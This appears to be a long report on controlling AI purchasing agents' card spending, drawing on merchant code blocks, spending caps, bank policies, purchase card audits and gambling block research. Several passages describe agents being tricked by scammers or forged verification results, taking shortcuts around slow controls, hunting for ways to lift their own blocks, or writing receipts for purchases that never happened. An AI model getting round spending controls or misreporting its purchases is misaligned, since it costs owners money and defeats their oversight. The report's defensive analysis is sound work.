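An allowlist also works better when the owner doesn't know every relevant code. To write a block, the owner has to think of every code a cash equivalent might carry, including 5972 for gold coins and 4814 for calling cards. If the prepaid card website has an ordinary retail code, as it might on a Mastercard, the block lets the payment through, while the allowlist still declines it.

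An allowlist also stops more legitimate purchases. An office supplier may have an unexpected code, and Veem warns that a merchant's category is not always obvious from its name. A large online marketplace may sell the right paper at the best price, but under a code that the owner hasn't allowed. In each case, the agent's payment is declined and someone has to change the list.

An allowlist is usually the better choice for an agent with a narrow job, such as buying stationery or booking flights. A household assistant that buys groceries, clothes and birthday presents needs so many categories that an allowlist would offer much less protection. Its owner has to rely more on a spending cap.

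### How a spending cap limits the loss

A cap limits what the agent can spend on cash equivalents that a category rule misses. For one card, the most it can spend is the cap for each period multiplied by the number of periods in which the card works. With several cards, the owner adds up the results:

maximum loss = (cap × periods for card 1) + (cap × periods for card 2) + …

Suppose the office-supplies agent has one card with a $500 cap that resets on the first of each month. It starts work on 20 March, and the owner cancels the card on 3 May. The agent has had the card for just over six weeks, but that period includes parts of three calendar months, so the agent could have spent $1,500. With two such cards, it could have spent $3,000.

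The period of a spending limit greatly affects how much an agent can spend. Stripe's default of $500 a day would allow up to $22,500 on a single card from 20 March to 3 May, far more than a limit of $500 a month would.

These figures cover everything the agent buys. If it spends $350 of its $500 on paper and toner in April, at most $150 is left for gift cards that month. An owner can therefore reduce the possible loss by setting the cap close to what the job normally costs.

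Stripe can also apply one limit across all of a cardholder's cards. With a shared cap of $500 a month, a second card wouldn't let the agent spend more. The shared cap fails if the agent can create new cardholders, because each would need a separate limit.

Stripe may take up to 30 seconds to add a payment to the running total, so an agent that buys from several websites in quick succession might briefly exceed the spending cap. Tips and fees that a merchant adds later can also push spending over it. A sensible owner would treat the calculated maximum as a close estimate and keep some money in reserve.

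Caps can apply to particular categories too. If the office wants coffee from the supermarket, the owner can add supermarkets to the allowlist with a limit of $40 a week. The agent could still spend the $40 on a gift card, but it couldn't turn the whole monthly budget into stored value there.

A spending cap doesn't help distinguish good purchases from bad ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid twice for the same data and spent $0.013 in total. Claude Opus 5.5 avoided the repeat charge by buying from a more expensive seller, but spent $0.022. Both stayed within the $0.024 budget.

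### Banks that refuse agents and banks that allow them

A bank can also refuse payments by agents altogether. JPMorgan Chase has moved in this direction for both bank accounts and cards.

JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said in October 2026 that the bank would not let just any outside agent into customer accounts. "You don't want rogue agents, and it could be thousands of them," he told analysts, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Agents can still read some account data through approved services, but they can't send money or pay bills. The bank says it is committed to secure connections for agents but has set no date for them, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026).

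This policy covers transfers from bank accounts, which category blocks miss because these transfers have no merchant code. Security is another good reason for it, because an agent that logs in with a customer's password has all of the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of what it did, as National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* (2026) points out.

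Banks also have a commercial reason to keep agents out, since an agent could move a customer's savings to an account that pays more interest. This could cost banks $47 billion a year, according to one estimate in National Law Review. There is little public evidence of harm so far. According to IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts*, reports in October described agents that appeared to act independently, but the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses.

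Other banks have taken different approaches to agents' access to accounts. Citigroup doesn't let outside agents log in or make transactions. Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said the bank was working with AI companies to make sure a person authorises money leaving an account. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo's terms have allowed customers to use agents at their own risk, and the bank treats everything the agents do as authorised. JPMorgan tries to keep agents out, but its terms will include a similar rule from January 2027. A JPMorgan customer whose agent gets in anyway and sends $200 to a scammer may then have to bear the loss.

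JPMorgan blocks agents that have a customer's card number, while agents use Citigroup, Bank of America and Capital One cards with customers' permission, according to Mint. JPMorgan has also been slow to adopt the card networks' agent tokens, which can carry details of what the customer wants to buy.

The case for refusing is that agents could bring more fraud and returns, and the rules on who pays for them are unclear. In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, put autonomous payment agents in the highest risk tier of its new framework for examiners. A refusal also stops gift card purchases at every kind of shop, including supermarkets, where a category block would stop grocery purchases too.

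But a bank can refuse an agent only if it recognises one. Executives at other large banks told the Wall Street Journal that recognising agents was difficult or even impossible. Michael Spelfogel, the president of Cardless, a card technology company working on agent payments, argued that banks could slow agents for a year or two but not stop people from using them.

Customers can already get around the refusal by having an agent pay a shop with one of Stripe's one-time virtual cards. Stripe can then charge the customer's Chase card for the same amount, so JPMorgan receives a charge from Stripe rather than from the shop. Any category block on the Chase card would depend on the merchant code Stripe uses for that charge.

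A dedicated agent card avoids much of the problem of recognizing agents, because the issuer knows from the card number that the buyer is probably an agent. The issuer can then apply a strict allowlist and a low spending cap without affecting the owner's own shopping.

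## What company and government purchase cards show

Employers faced a similar problem long before AI agents could make payments. Many give staff purchase cards, which charge supplies and services to the employer's account, and block some merchant codes on them. Public bodies often publish their card rules and audits, which provide a fair amount of evidence on who can lift a block and what happens to gift cards bought despite the block.

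### The Defense Department's two tiers

The US Defense Department blocks risky merchant codes and also bans gift cards by written rule. Its policy reaches Army cardholders through the U.S. Army's *Department of the Army Government Purchase Card Operating Procedures* (2024), which set a usual limit of $10,000 for a simple purchase and prohibit money orders, foreign currency, wire transfers and gift cards. The Army treats a gift card as a cash advance because people can easily misappropriate it. A cardholder can't buy one even to get goods from a shop that doesn't take the Army's card. (The Department of Defense (2025) has since replaced the guidebook behind these procedures, so some details may have changed.)

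The bank that issues the cards enforces the blocks on merchant codes. *Merchant Authorization Controls (MAC)*, the part of the Army's procedures that covers blocked merchants, lists 27 "very high risk" codes in Tier 1. The bank puts a hard block on these codes, declining every payment unless an official has approved an exception. Eight of them cover cash and financial services: 4829, 6010, 6011, 6012, 6051, 6211, 6532 and 6533. The others include codes for gambling, fines, taxes, timeshares and dating services.

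Although the cards use Mastercard's codes, Tier 1 leaves out 6538 and 6540, which cover money going out, and 6050, which covers quasi-cash from a bank. Tier 2 may include them, but an owner who copies the Tier 1 list onto a Mastercard agent card should add all three.

Tier 2 is for high-risk codes, and the Army can customise which of them the bank blocks. The two tiers also differ in who can make an exception:

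| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Hard block on every card | Customisable |
| Who can approve an exception | The official who runs the card programme for the whole Army | A coordinator one level below |
| Review after an approved purchase | Always generates a review case | No automatic case |

The local coordinator, who manages the card day to day, can't approve an exception in either tier. Every Tier 1 purchase also generates a review case, so someone checks it again even after a senior official has approved it.

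The Tier 1 block doesn't stop a cardholder from buying a gift card at a supermarket, because it doesn't include the supermarket code. The U.S. Army divides its controls into preventive ones, such as approval before payment, detective ones, such as reconciling monthly invoices, and directive ones, such as written policies. The Tier 1 block is preventive, while the gift card ban is directive. A billing official, who supervises the cardholder's spending, must also approve each purchase in advance, but the bank doesn't check whether the items bought match what the official approved. For an agent, the equivalent of the Army's ban would be an instruction never to buy gift cards.

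### Lifting a block for one purchase

Suppose an Army office needs something from a merchant with a blocked code. The cardholder or billing official has to send the local coordinator eight items:

1. the merchant's name and address
2. a description of the item or service
3. the exact amount
4. the estimated date of the purchase
5. the cardholder's name and the last four digits of the card number
6. a justification for the purchase
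7. what the office did to find another seller without a blocked code
8. the blocked code, if known.

The local coordinator forwards the request to the official who can approve it. If the official agrees, the coordinator changes the card's settings and the cardholder asks the merchant to charge the card again. After the payment goes through, the coordinator restores the block.

The coordinator has to remember this last step, but some card software can end an exception automatically. Blackbaud, a software company, tells administrators to enter the number of payments an override covers (up to nine), how long it lasts (up to 99 hours) and the maximum amount (up to $99,999). An owner could set much tighter limits for an agent, such as one payment, one hour and the exact price. The override would still apply to a merchant code rather than a product, so if a bank sold both financial advice and money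 orders under the same code, the agent could buy either one.

### Wrong codes and false declines

Sometimes a block stops a legitimate purchase because the merchant has the wrong code. The Army tells the cardholder to ask the bank which code the payment needs. The cardholder and billing official then talk to the coordinator about changing the card's settings, and they need the usual approval if the code is in Tier 1 or Tier 2.

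The University of Wisconsin System prefers to have the merchant's code corrected. A campus administrator asks the vendor to check with its bank and, if appropriate, request a change. A corrected code solves the problem for every buyer, but the vendor has to cooperate, and the purchase may have to wait.

Delays are common even for undisputed purchases. Boston University's *MCC Override Request Form* gives a response time of two to three business days. In an emergency, authorised state administrators in Texas can phone for help at any hour under Citi's *Emergency Procedures for Opening MCC Codes*. At Michigan Tech, more than four attempts at a prohibited purchase in one day disable the card until the next day.

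Michigan Tech's rule would be more useful and more disruptive on an agent card. An agent could make five attempts in a few minutes, so the lockout would stop an agent that tried shop after shop for a gift card. It would also stop an agent that misread an error message and kept retrying a legitimate order.

A slow override process is also risky because an agent that has to wait three days for printer paper may look for another way to pay, much as agents took shortcuts in Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tests.

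It is hard to establish how often category blocks cause false declines, because auditors mostly examine payments that went through. But the lists of blocked categories suggest a trade-off between preventing gift card purchases and allowing ordinary ones. Michigan Tech blocks restaurants, bakeries, florists, wholesale clubs and convenience stores, along with cash-related codes such as 4829 and 6540. This rules out many places that might sell gift cards, along with a lot of ordinary shopping, yet the published list doesn't include supermarkets or department stores.

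Allowlists can have similar gaps. Wisconsin's standard travel allowlist consists mostly of codes for hotels, airlines and other transport. It also includes petrol stations and code 5499, which covers convenience stores, presumably so that travellers can buy fuel and snacks. An AI travel agent restricted to this list could therefore buy a gift card at a convenience store.

### What auditors found about gift cards

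Some employers let staff buy gift cards, for example to thank research volunteers. UNC Greensboro's *Departmental Expense and P-Card Internal Audit* (2025) gives the most detailed account of what happened to them. In the year to June 2024, staff used purchase cards to buy over $176,000 of gift cards. The auditors examined 148 of these transactions, which covered 1,786 gift cards worth $54,910, and found several kinds of missing record:

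| Problem | Gift cards | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No documented approval | 65 | $9,475 |
| No itemised receipt | 181 | $6,630 |
| Handed out, but no recipient identified | 235 | Not given |
| Handed out, but no confirmation that the recipient got it | 886 | Not given |
| Still not handed out after more than ten months | 451 | $7,540 |
| No inventory or hand-out record | 13 | $865 |

The auditors found no fraud and blamed most of the problems on staff not knowing the rules. They also searched grocery and department store receipts for gift cards that staff hadn't declared, and found none. They had chosen risky transactions to review, so these results don't represent all of the university's spending.

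In a sample of 107 transactions, the Delaware Office of Auditor of Accounts' *Fiscal Year 2018 Higher Education Procurement Card* (2020) found that Delaware State University had bought 120 Visa gift cards for $4,180 in a single purchase. Managers could produce only the bank's record of the transaction, which did not show who received the cards. Neither a category block nor a receipt check caught the problem, and the audit appeared 22 months after the end of the financial year. The auditors recommended tracking each gift card by number until the final recipient signs for it.

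The University of Texas at Austin's *Research Participant Payments* (2025) found that the purchasing department didn't carry out the gift card audits that university policy required. Electronic gift cards bought through one service accounted for $2.2 million of payments to research volunteers over three financial years, and the university didn't monitor them centrally. Researchers had also set up individual payment accounts that nobody else could access, which made it hard to recover unused money if a researcher left. An AI agent that opens its own account with a gift card seller could cause the same problem.

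Other audits describe deliberate misuse. The Arizona Auditor General's *Fraud Prevention Alert* (2026) reviews 12 investigations from 2016 to 2025 into personal purchases on public bodies' cards. Losses ranged from $1,135 to $167,518 per case and totaled nearly $500,000. The purchases included gift cards, but the alert gives no separate total for them. NBC Washington reported that at least four state employees in Maryland bought questionable personal items or gift cards, and that some then submitted fake or altered receipts.

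Gift card purchases on company and government cards are often legitimate. The Arizona Daily Star reported that University of Arizona staff gave 20 Target gift cards to middle school students at a public health event, and that auditors objected because the university hadn't documented the public purpose. USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Expense Purchase Card Use* (2025) examined 379 transactions worth $367,462 and reported no gift card misuse, but recommended that the Inspection Service start tracking the cash equivalents it buys.

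Wider audits of federal cards also found missing paperwork much more often than theft. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, estimated in 2008 that nearly 41% of purchase card transactions lacked proper authorisation or independent confirmation that the goods had arrived. Its 2017 follow-up, listed in GSA SmartPay's *Government Purchase Cards*, found little evidence of potential fraud in small purchases but continuing problems with documentation. More recently, the HHS Office of Inspector General's report *The Office of Intergovernmental and External Affairs Purchase Card Program* found that 44 of 50 selected purchases lacked supporting documents. When records are this poor, auditors may be unable to tell an innocent purchase from a theft.

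These audits provide little evidence of how many gift card purchases category blocks prevented, because a declined payment leaves no gift card for auditors to find. But they show that when a purchase got through, the employer often had to rely on receipts and later reviews that worked badly.

### Receipts that the buyer supplies

True Link also relies on itemised receipts, since its prepaid cards can't block gift card purchases. Its other suggestion is to block a whole category and then allow particular shops. For example, an administrator who wants to prevent alcohol purchases can block all grocery stores except those that don't sell alcohol. This would be harder for gift cards, since so many grocery stores sell them, but it could work for an agent that buys from a few specialist suppliers.

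Itemised receipts are useful only if someone checks them. Supervisors at Maryland's property assessment department approved 23 months of one employee's purchase logs despite missing or illegible documents, according to the Maryland Office of Legislative Audits' *Allegations Related to Possible Violations of State Laws, Regulations, and Policies* (2025). In one month, 16 of 33 transactions lacked usable documentation. The employee made about 530 payments over five years, and the department had no documents for at least 230 of them, worth $41,400.

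The Maryland auditors didn't report any gift cards, but where receipts were missing, they used item records that some merchants had sent to the card system after the sale. These showed that one $376 purchase included dog food and steaks. The employee couldn't have altered the records, which matters because some employees in the Arizona investigations forged receipts or statements to hide what they had bought.

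An agent's receipts can be wrong even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. Operator reported the wrong total for the eggs it bought for Geoffrey Fowler, and a model can write a convincing receipt for a purchase that never happened. The owner should get the receipt from the merchant, for example by having order confirmations sent to a mailbox the agent can't edit, and compare it with the card statement. The statement confirms the amount and the merchant, but usually doesn't show whether $200 was spent on toner or a gift card.

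### What carries over from employees to agents

The code rules can be applied to AI agents almost unchanged, because the issuer declines a purchase under a blocked code whether a soldier or a program enters the card number. Approval by a second person can also be applied to agents. An agent could fill in the Army's eight-item request, but it would be justifying its own purchase, so the person who approves it should check the seller and the product on the merchant's website.

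The State of Alaska tells its card administrators not to let their delegates change merchant codes, and an owner could apply the same rule to an agent. Having another AI model give the approval would save time but is riskier than using a person, because a forged document that fools the buying agent, like the fake verification result in Uchibeke's tests, might also fool the reviewing agent.

Much of the rest of the system relies on consequences for the cardholder. The U.S. Army lists counselling, demotion, dismissal, loss of security clearance and criminal prosecution. All 12 Arizona investigations led to criminal charges. These threats may deter an employee tempted by a gift card, but an agent has no salary, savings or career to lose. The owner can shut it down or replace it, which prevents further purchases but doesn't recover the money.

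The Army already worries about cardholders it can't hold responsible. It warns commanders to think carefully before giving cards to foreign employees in countries where local law or a treaty limits their financial liability or the discipline they can face. The Delaware auditors raised a similar concern about a consultant and a part-time employee who held university cards. The consultant in particular fell outside the normal staff rules, and nothing ensured that the card would be returned.

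Making a named person responsible for each agent card is probably the best substitute, because that person would have a reason to set a sensible limit and read the receipts. But it would be unfair to hold them liable for purchases they couldn't practically prevent, such as a gift card from a supermarket on the allowlist.

Agents can also fail together. If an employer has 50 cardholders, one dishonest employee doesn't make the other 49 dishonest. But 50 agents running on the same model might all follow the same scammer's instructions, so the employer should estimate its possible loss by adding up the spending limits on all 50 cards.

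### How much an agent can spend before a review

Reviews of purchase cards often happen monthly. Oklahoma's central services agency, OMES, loads card data once a month and reviews the purchases afterward, according to its *Purchase Card Flags and How to Correct*. In the U.S. Army, software assigns flagged purchases for review every day, but the Army's *Data Mining Case Review and Closure* gives the billing official until 15 days after the billing cycle ends to finish, and the local coordinator until 30 days after.

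A purchase made on the first day of a 30-day cycle could therefore wait 45 days for the billing official and 60 days for the coordinator to close the case. Actual reviews can take far longer than the rules allow. In the Delaware audit, a third of the 86 transactions tested for timeliness took more than 40 days to get final approval, and the slowest took 459 days.

The table shows the most an agent could spend on one card in that time, assuming that the agent starts on the first day of a cycle, a monthly cap resets every 30 days, and nobody notices anything before the review.

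| First effective review | Cap of $500 a month | Cap of $500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| End of the first day | $500 | $500 |
| End of the billing cycle, day 30 | $500 | $15,000 |
| Army billing official's deadline, day 45 | $1,000 | $22,500 |
| Army coordinator's deadline, day 60 | $1,000 | $30,000 |
| Slowest approval in Delaware, day 459 | $8,000 | $229,500 |

A spending cap can work even when the other controls have failed. Stars and Stripes (2025) reported that an airman withdrew more than $10,500 at two Maryland casinos with a government card between April and August 2023. Nine more attempts, totaling $3,500, failed because the card had reached its limit.

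The airman's withdrawals took about four months. An agent could use up its cap within minutes and spend the gift card codes the same day, so even a prompt monthly review might come too late to recover anything. An alert for each purchase gives the owner a better chance of reaching the gift card company in time. If the owner can check only once a month, the monthly cap should be an amount they can afford to lose.

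## What bank gambling blocks show

Bank records can show how much spending a category block prevents, which audits of purchase cards can't. Many British banks let customers block gambling payments on their cards, and researchers have compared some customers' spending before and after they turned the block on. Several governments have also made gambling blocks compulsory, so there is some evidence on people who never asked for one.

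### How a gambling block works

The customer turns on the block in the bank's app, by phone or at a branch. The issuer then declines card payments with code 7995, which covers betting, lottery tickets and casino chips. A US issuer also needs to block 7800, 7801 and 7802, the codes for government lotteries, licensed online casinos and licensed racing. Banks can also add particular merchants to the block. Monzo, a British app-based bank, has added gambling operators that it didn't recognise at first.

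The block stays on until the customer asks to turn it off, and most banks then keep declining gambling payments for a waiting period, which gives an impulse time to pass. GamCare's *Everything You Need to Know About Bank Gambling Blocks*, a guide from a British support charity, covers 18 banks. Twelve have a 48-hour wait, five have a 72-hour wait, and one offers a choice from two days to a year. Nationwide, Britain's biggest building society, told the Press Association that it chose 72 hours because gambling is so emotionally charged, according to LBC's *Nationwide records 9% jump in spending on gambling*.

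Monzo customers can choose a delay of between 24 hours and 364 days for turning off their gambling block, according to Bond (2025), *Three ways firms can improve the Bank Gambling Block*. To turn it off, they also have to talk to Monzo's support staff, who ask whether their situation has changed, according to the Gambling Commission's *Block gambling payments with your bank*.

By 2024, 81% of British firms had a gambling block, according to Bond, who works for the charity Money and Mental Health. But in Nationwide's February 2026 survey of 2,000 gamblers, 19% did not know that the blocks existed.

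A gambling block usually covers only one card, so customers have to set it up separately on each card. It may also end when the bank replaces the card, according to *Final Report Unique Position*, a study on Queen Mary University of London's website.

### Why the gambling code catches more than gambling

Visa has different rules for gambling in person and online. A casino with a gift shop uses code 7995 for its chips and another code for its souvenirs. An online merchant that conducts any gambling must use 7995 for all its transactions.

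A customer with a gambling block can't buy a football shirt from a sports website that also takes bets, because the purchase carries the gambling code. A block on gift cards can miss those a shop sells as a sideline, because the shop normally uses its ordinary code for every sale. The table shows what happens on a Visa card that blocks 7995, the gambling code, and 6540, the code for businesses that mainly sell stored value.

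| Purchase | Code | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £20 bet on the sports website | 7995 | Declined |
| £30 football shirt from the same website | 7995 | Declined |
| £200 gift card from a gift card specialist | 6540 | Declined |
| £200 gift card from a supermarket website | 5411 | Approved |
| £40 of groceries from the same supermarket | 5411 | Approved |

Visa also applies the gambling code, 7995, to one indirect way of funding gambling. If a customer buys cryptocurrency to load a gambling wallet, the payment must carry that code instead of 6051, because the customer intends to gamble.

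Visa could in theory treat gift cards like online gambling and make every online shop that sells them code all its sales as 6540. A block on 6540 would then stop nearly every gift card purchase on a correctly coded site, but it would also stop purchases of groceries and everything else those shops sell. Because so many ordinary shops sell gift cards, an agent with this block could buy very little.

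The rule for gambling in person would be a better model, because the shop would use merchant code 6540 only for the gift card. But GamCare warns that a bank can't block a lottery ticket bought with groceries, even though code 7995 covers lottery tickets. A card payment has one merchant code for the whole basket. For the rule to work, the supermarket would have to charge for gift cards separately, and its checkout would have to enforce this.

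### Spending before and after a block

The most detailed figures come from the Behavioural Insights Team's *Gambling bank transaction analysis, Part 1* (2021), which used Monzo's records from May 2018 to November 2019. The researchers had data on 353 gamblers for both the week before and the week after they first switched on the block. In the week before, 160 of them gambled by card. In the week after, 14 did. (The published percentages, 58% and 5%, don't match these counts, which work out at 45% and 4% of the 353.)

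The amounts also fell sharply. "Heavier" gamblers are those whose monthly deposits were at least the average for all gamblers in the data.

| Average per person per day | All days on record | Week before the block | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling deposits, 260 lighter gamblers | £0.90 | £5.40 | £0.00 |
| Gambling deposits, 93 heavier gamblers | £23.60 | £71.80 | £3.80 |
| Gambling deposits, all 353 | £6.90 | £22.90 | £1.00 |
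| Cash withdrawals, all 353 | £4.10 | £4.20 | £5.00 |

Average deposits fell from £22.90 to £1.00 a day, or by 96%, but the block probably didn't cause the whole fall. People tended to switch it on after an unusually heavy week, and many would have deposited less the following week anyway. A return to the usual £6.90 a day would account for £16 of the £21.90 fall, though deposits dropped well below that level. The study had no comparison group of similar gamblers without a block, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the block.

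The block seems to have worked almost completely while it was on. Eleven of the 353 people turned it off within the week, which may explain much of the remaining gambling. Some payments could also have been for bets placed before the block that took a day or two to reach the account.

There is little sign that people switched to cash. Cash withdrawals rose by 80p a day, so even if all the extra money went on gambling, it would have offset less than 4% of the fall in card deposits.

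The longer-term results are less impressive. Of the 385 gamblers in the data who used the block, 138 later lifted it, and 106 of those kept it off for more than 30 days. Heavier gamblers were more likely to lift it (43%) than lighter ones (33%).

Of the 4,087 block users in the sample, 3,702 had made no gambling payments in the period, and only 20 of these ever lifted the block. Earlier research had found that many people use the block to protect against fraud. Their situation is probably the closest parallel to that of an office-supplies agent with a block on money transfers. The agent never needs to make a transfer, so the block barely inconveniences the owner, who has no reason to lift it.

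### Fewer card payments or less gambling

Monzo's records don't show gambling from other banks' accounts or through most e-wallets (services that hold money or card details and pay merchants for the customer). This is a serious gap, because few people used an app-only bank as their main account. Some of the 353 may have stopped gambling through Monzo but continued elsewhere.

Surveys suggest that 15% to 35% of people who use card gambling blocks get around them, some by using cash. The range comes from a 2020 study by the University of Bristol's Personal Finance Research Centre, cited by the Behavioural Insights Team.

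According to Dagens PS's *Spelberoende förlorade huspengarna*, a British Santander customer received £25,000 from a house sale in July 2025 and gambled away about £16,000 within a month. In August he told the bank about his addiction. Six days later, it blocked online payments from his main account, but he kept gambling by moving money to a second account linked to a top-up card. Santander didn't block that account until 1 October. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and banks, ordered Santander to refund his losses from the day he asked for help until 17 September, with interest. It found that the bank should have explained which blocks he needed.

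Gambling blocks can also miss bank transfers, which carry no merchant code. Monzo's *We're running a pilot with TrueLayer* announced a test to block gambling payments made directly from bank accounts. Monzo has also called on the British government to publish gambling firms' bank account details, so that banks can recognise transfers to them.

The value of declined payments can also be misleading. One British firm reported blocking over £9 million of gambling payments in 2024, according to Bond, but its customers may not have gambled £9 million less. If someone tries the same £100 deposit five times, the bank may count £500 of blocked payments. If the person then deposits £100 from another bank, the block hasn't reduced their gambling.

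Other evidence on voluntary blocks is weaker still. The peer-reviewed study *Voluntary Self-Exclusion and Contingency Management* asked an online panel and a group of students about three ways to limit gambling. On a seven-point scale, support for encouraging someone to use a bank block averaged 6.2 in the panel and 6.0 among the students, higher than for website-blocking software or a national self-exclusion scheme. These ratings are opinions about what would help and don't show how blocks affected anyone's gambling.

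*Financial institutions as harm reducers* (Behavioural Insights Team, 2026) reports a large randomised trial of messages promoting gambling blocks, not of the blocks themselves. The trial covered 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had each spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days. The bank sent some of them one of two messages about its gambling blocks and spending limits, and sent the others nothing. Although 64% of recipients opened the message, only 1.1% of one group and 0.8% of the other set up a block or limit, compared with 1.0% of those who received no message. Over 11 weeks, gambling deposits in the two groups fell by 1.2% and 3.0% relative to the comparison group, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

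Too few people took up the tools for the trial to show how well a block works. But it does suggest that relying on users to find and switch on a block is a poor way to protect people at risk. A provider of agent cards could avoid this problem by blocking cash equivalents by default and letting the owner remove the block.

### Compulsory blocks in the United States

US card issuers began to block online gambling before any federal law required it. In its 2002 report *Internet Gambling*, GAO found that Visa and Mastercard had set up codes that let issuers recognise gambling payments, and that many large issuers were declining them. The issuers worried about unclear laws and customers who wouldn't pay their gambling debts. Customers could still fund bets through online payment services that stood between the card and the gambling site, and some sites used false codes.

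In 2006, Congress passed the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act, which bars gambling businesses from knowingly accepting most kinds of payment for unlawful online bets. Regulation GG, which implements the Act's payment controls, requires payment companies to have reasonable procedures to identify and stop those payments. These companies had to comply from June 2010.

The regulation treats cards and bank transfers differently. A card issuer can comply by declining payments with certain merchant and transaction codes. For most transfers and cheques, the main duty falls on the gambling business's own bank, which can check what kind of customer it has. The gambler's bank usually can't tell what a transfer is for.

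The amount of gambling the Act prevented is hard to estimate. PartyGaming, then a leading online poker company, stopped serving US customers as soon as the Act became law, years before banks had to comply with Regulation GG, so it was responding to legal risk rather than declined cards. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker kept serving US customers until federal prosecutors took legal action against them in 2011.

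The blocks also stopped some lawful gambling. When New Jersey allowed licensed online casinos in 2013, some banks declined payments to them because code 7995 covered both legal and illegal gambling. The separate US codes for licensed gambling now make it easier for an issuer to allow legal payments and block illegal ones.

### The British and Australian credit card bans

Britain banned gambling with credit cards in April 2020 to stop people from betting with borrowed money. Debit cards remained legal. The ban made gambling companies responsible for refusing credit cards, including those used through e-wallets. Credit cards were already a small part of the market, making up 5.7% of online deposits in an earlier study of 139,152 gambling accounts, according to SBC News' *NatCen* (2024).

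The ban worked well as a payment control. One large bank told the Gambling Commission that credit card payments under merchant code 7995 had fallen to a very low level, according to Focus Gaming News' *Gambling Commission hails success of credit card ban*. Wiggin, a law firm, reported that most of the remaining payments were for lotteries and competitions outside the ban, and that cash withdrawals from credit cards did not jump when the ban began. The Commission found no systemic breaches by gambling companies.

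The ban did much less to stop people from borrowing. NatCen, a British research institute, studied it using survey data and interviews with gamblers, their families and organisations involved in the ban. NatCen found little effect on borrowing, according to Payment Expert's *NatCen finds UK gambling credit card ban had little impact on borrowing* (2024), and no effect on high-risk gamblers, according to SBC News. Focus Gaming News' *Report highlights mixed impact of British ban on gambling with credit cards* reported that people faced more obstacles but found other ways to borrow for gambling.

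The Gambling Commission had expected some of this. Its interim evaluation found that gamblers knew of legal ways around the ban and that the most motivated would probably use them. If someone withdraws cash on a credit card and bets with it, neither the bank nor the gambling company can trace the money, so the Commission said it couldn't extend the ban to these cases.

The ban began just as the pandemic closed betting shops and stopped most sport, so simply comparing gambling before and after would be unreliable. According to the Gambling Commission, the interim evaluation relied heavily on a quarterly survey of about 2,000 adults, only some of whom gambled, and an eight-day online panel of 30 people. People may also not admit to borrowing for gambling, or may misremember it.

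Australia banned credit cards for online betting in June 2024, with an exemption for lotteries. The ban also covers cryptocurrency, which closes one obvious alternative. From 1 January 2027, banks and other payment companies must also block payments to illegal gambling sites, according to Tupikova (2026) in *ACMA Guides Banks on Blocking Illegal Gambling Payments*. Evans (2026) reports in *Australia introduces new guidance to cut off payments to illegal gambling sites* that the target is unlicensed services. Blocking code 7995 would be too broad, because licensed bookmakers use it too, and would miss some illegal sites that don't use it. Banks will therefore need to know which merchants are illegal.

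### Would a waiting period stop an agent?

A waiting period works on a gambler because the urge to gamble may pass. An agent whose instructions haven't changed still has the same reason to buy a gift card when the wait ends. If it could lift its own block after 48 hours, it could ask on Monday and buy the card on Wednesday. While it waited, it could retry the payment every ten minutes without getting tired or embarrassed.

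It is better for the owner to give the agent no way to lift the block. A bank can't easily do this to a gambler, who owns the money and has a right to change their mind, so how often Monzo customers lifted their blocks is a poor guide to how often an agent would escape one. But an agent that reads the owner's email might find a login link or confirmation code for the card's settings, so the owner should have the card provider send these somewhere the agent can't read.

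A waiting period could still protect the owner. Suppose a scammer convinces an agent that a supplier needs a $200 gift card within the hour, and the agent asks its owner to lift the block. A busy owner might agree, but with a 24-hour wait, the deadline would pass and the owner would have time to phone the supplier. If the wait applied only to cash equivalents, it would do little harm, because in a real emergency the owner could make the purchase with their own card. It would be much more annoying if it also delayed ordinary purchases, such as printer paper from a new shop.

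The British ban is a better guide than the Monzo figures to how an agent set on buying stored value would behave, because Monzo's customers had chosen to stop, at least for the moment, and many of the people affected by the ban had not. The high-risk gamblers continued to borrow because they had other sources of credit. An agent can use only the payment methods it has access to, and it can't withdraw cash from a machine, so its owner can close off the alternatives more thoroughly than a government can for gamblers.

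The owner has to find every payment method the agent can use. Santander's customer needed only one unblocked account, and an agent might have a second card saved in a browser, a PayPal login or access to a bank account. Blocking the whole account is also safer than blocking one card. A card-level block may disappear when the issuer replaces the card, and an agent that gets a new card number for each purchase would need a new block every time.

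An owner can also check for substitution more easily than the gambling researchers could, because all the accounts belong to the same person or company. If the issuer declines a $200 gift card purchase, the owner can look for other payments of about $200 over the next few hours, including bank transfers and supermarket purchases. Five declined attempts followed by a $200 supermarket order would be a good reason to freeze the card and ask for the receipt.

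## When the merchant's code does not reveal the cash equivalent

A gift card payment can carry an ordinary merchant code for four different reasons, and each has a different remedy.

| Why the code gives no sign of a gift card | Example | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop mainly sells other things | A supermarket sells a gift card under 5411 | The card network, by requiring a separate code, or the shop, by choosing to use one |
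| A go-between takes the payment | A marketplace charges the card for a seller's gift card | The marketplace or wallet operator, with its acquirer |
| The code is a mistake or out of date | A greeting card shop now sells mostly gift cards | The acquirer or payment facilitator |
| The seller lied about its business | A gift card seller poses as a bookshop | The acquirer, by closing the account, under pressure from the network |

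### Ordinary shops and their own balances

Under the primary-business rule, a supermarket's code is correct even if it also sells a lot of gift cards, so its acquirer has nothing to correct. The code can also cover goods the store doesn't own. In one of Visa's examples, perfume companies lease space in a department store and sell their own stock there. Visa treats the store as the merchant for all of these sales because customers can pay at any till and take complaints to the store. Sales of other companies' gift cards would presumably count as the store's too.

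Few people think of the prepaid balance in a retailer's own app as a gift card, so it is easy to overlook. In a guide to digital wallets, Visa (2024) tells companies whose shops all share one merchant code to process these top-ups as ordinary purchases. If an agent adds $100 to a coffee chain's app, the issuer sees $100 spent at a coffee chain, with no label marking it as account funding.

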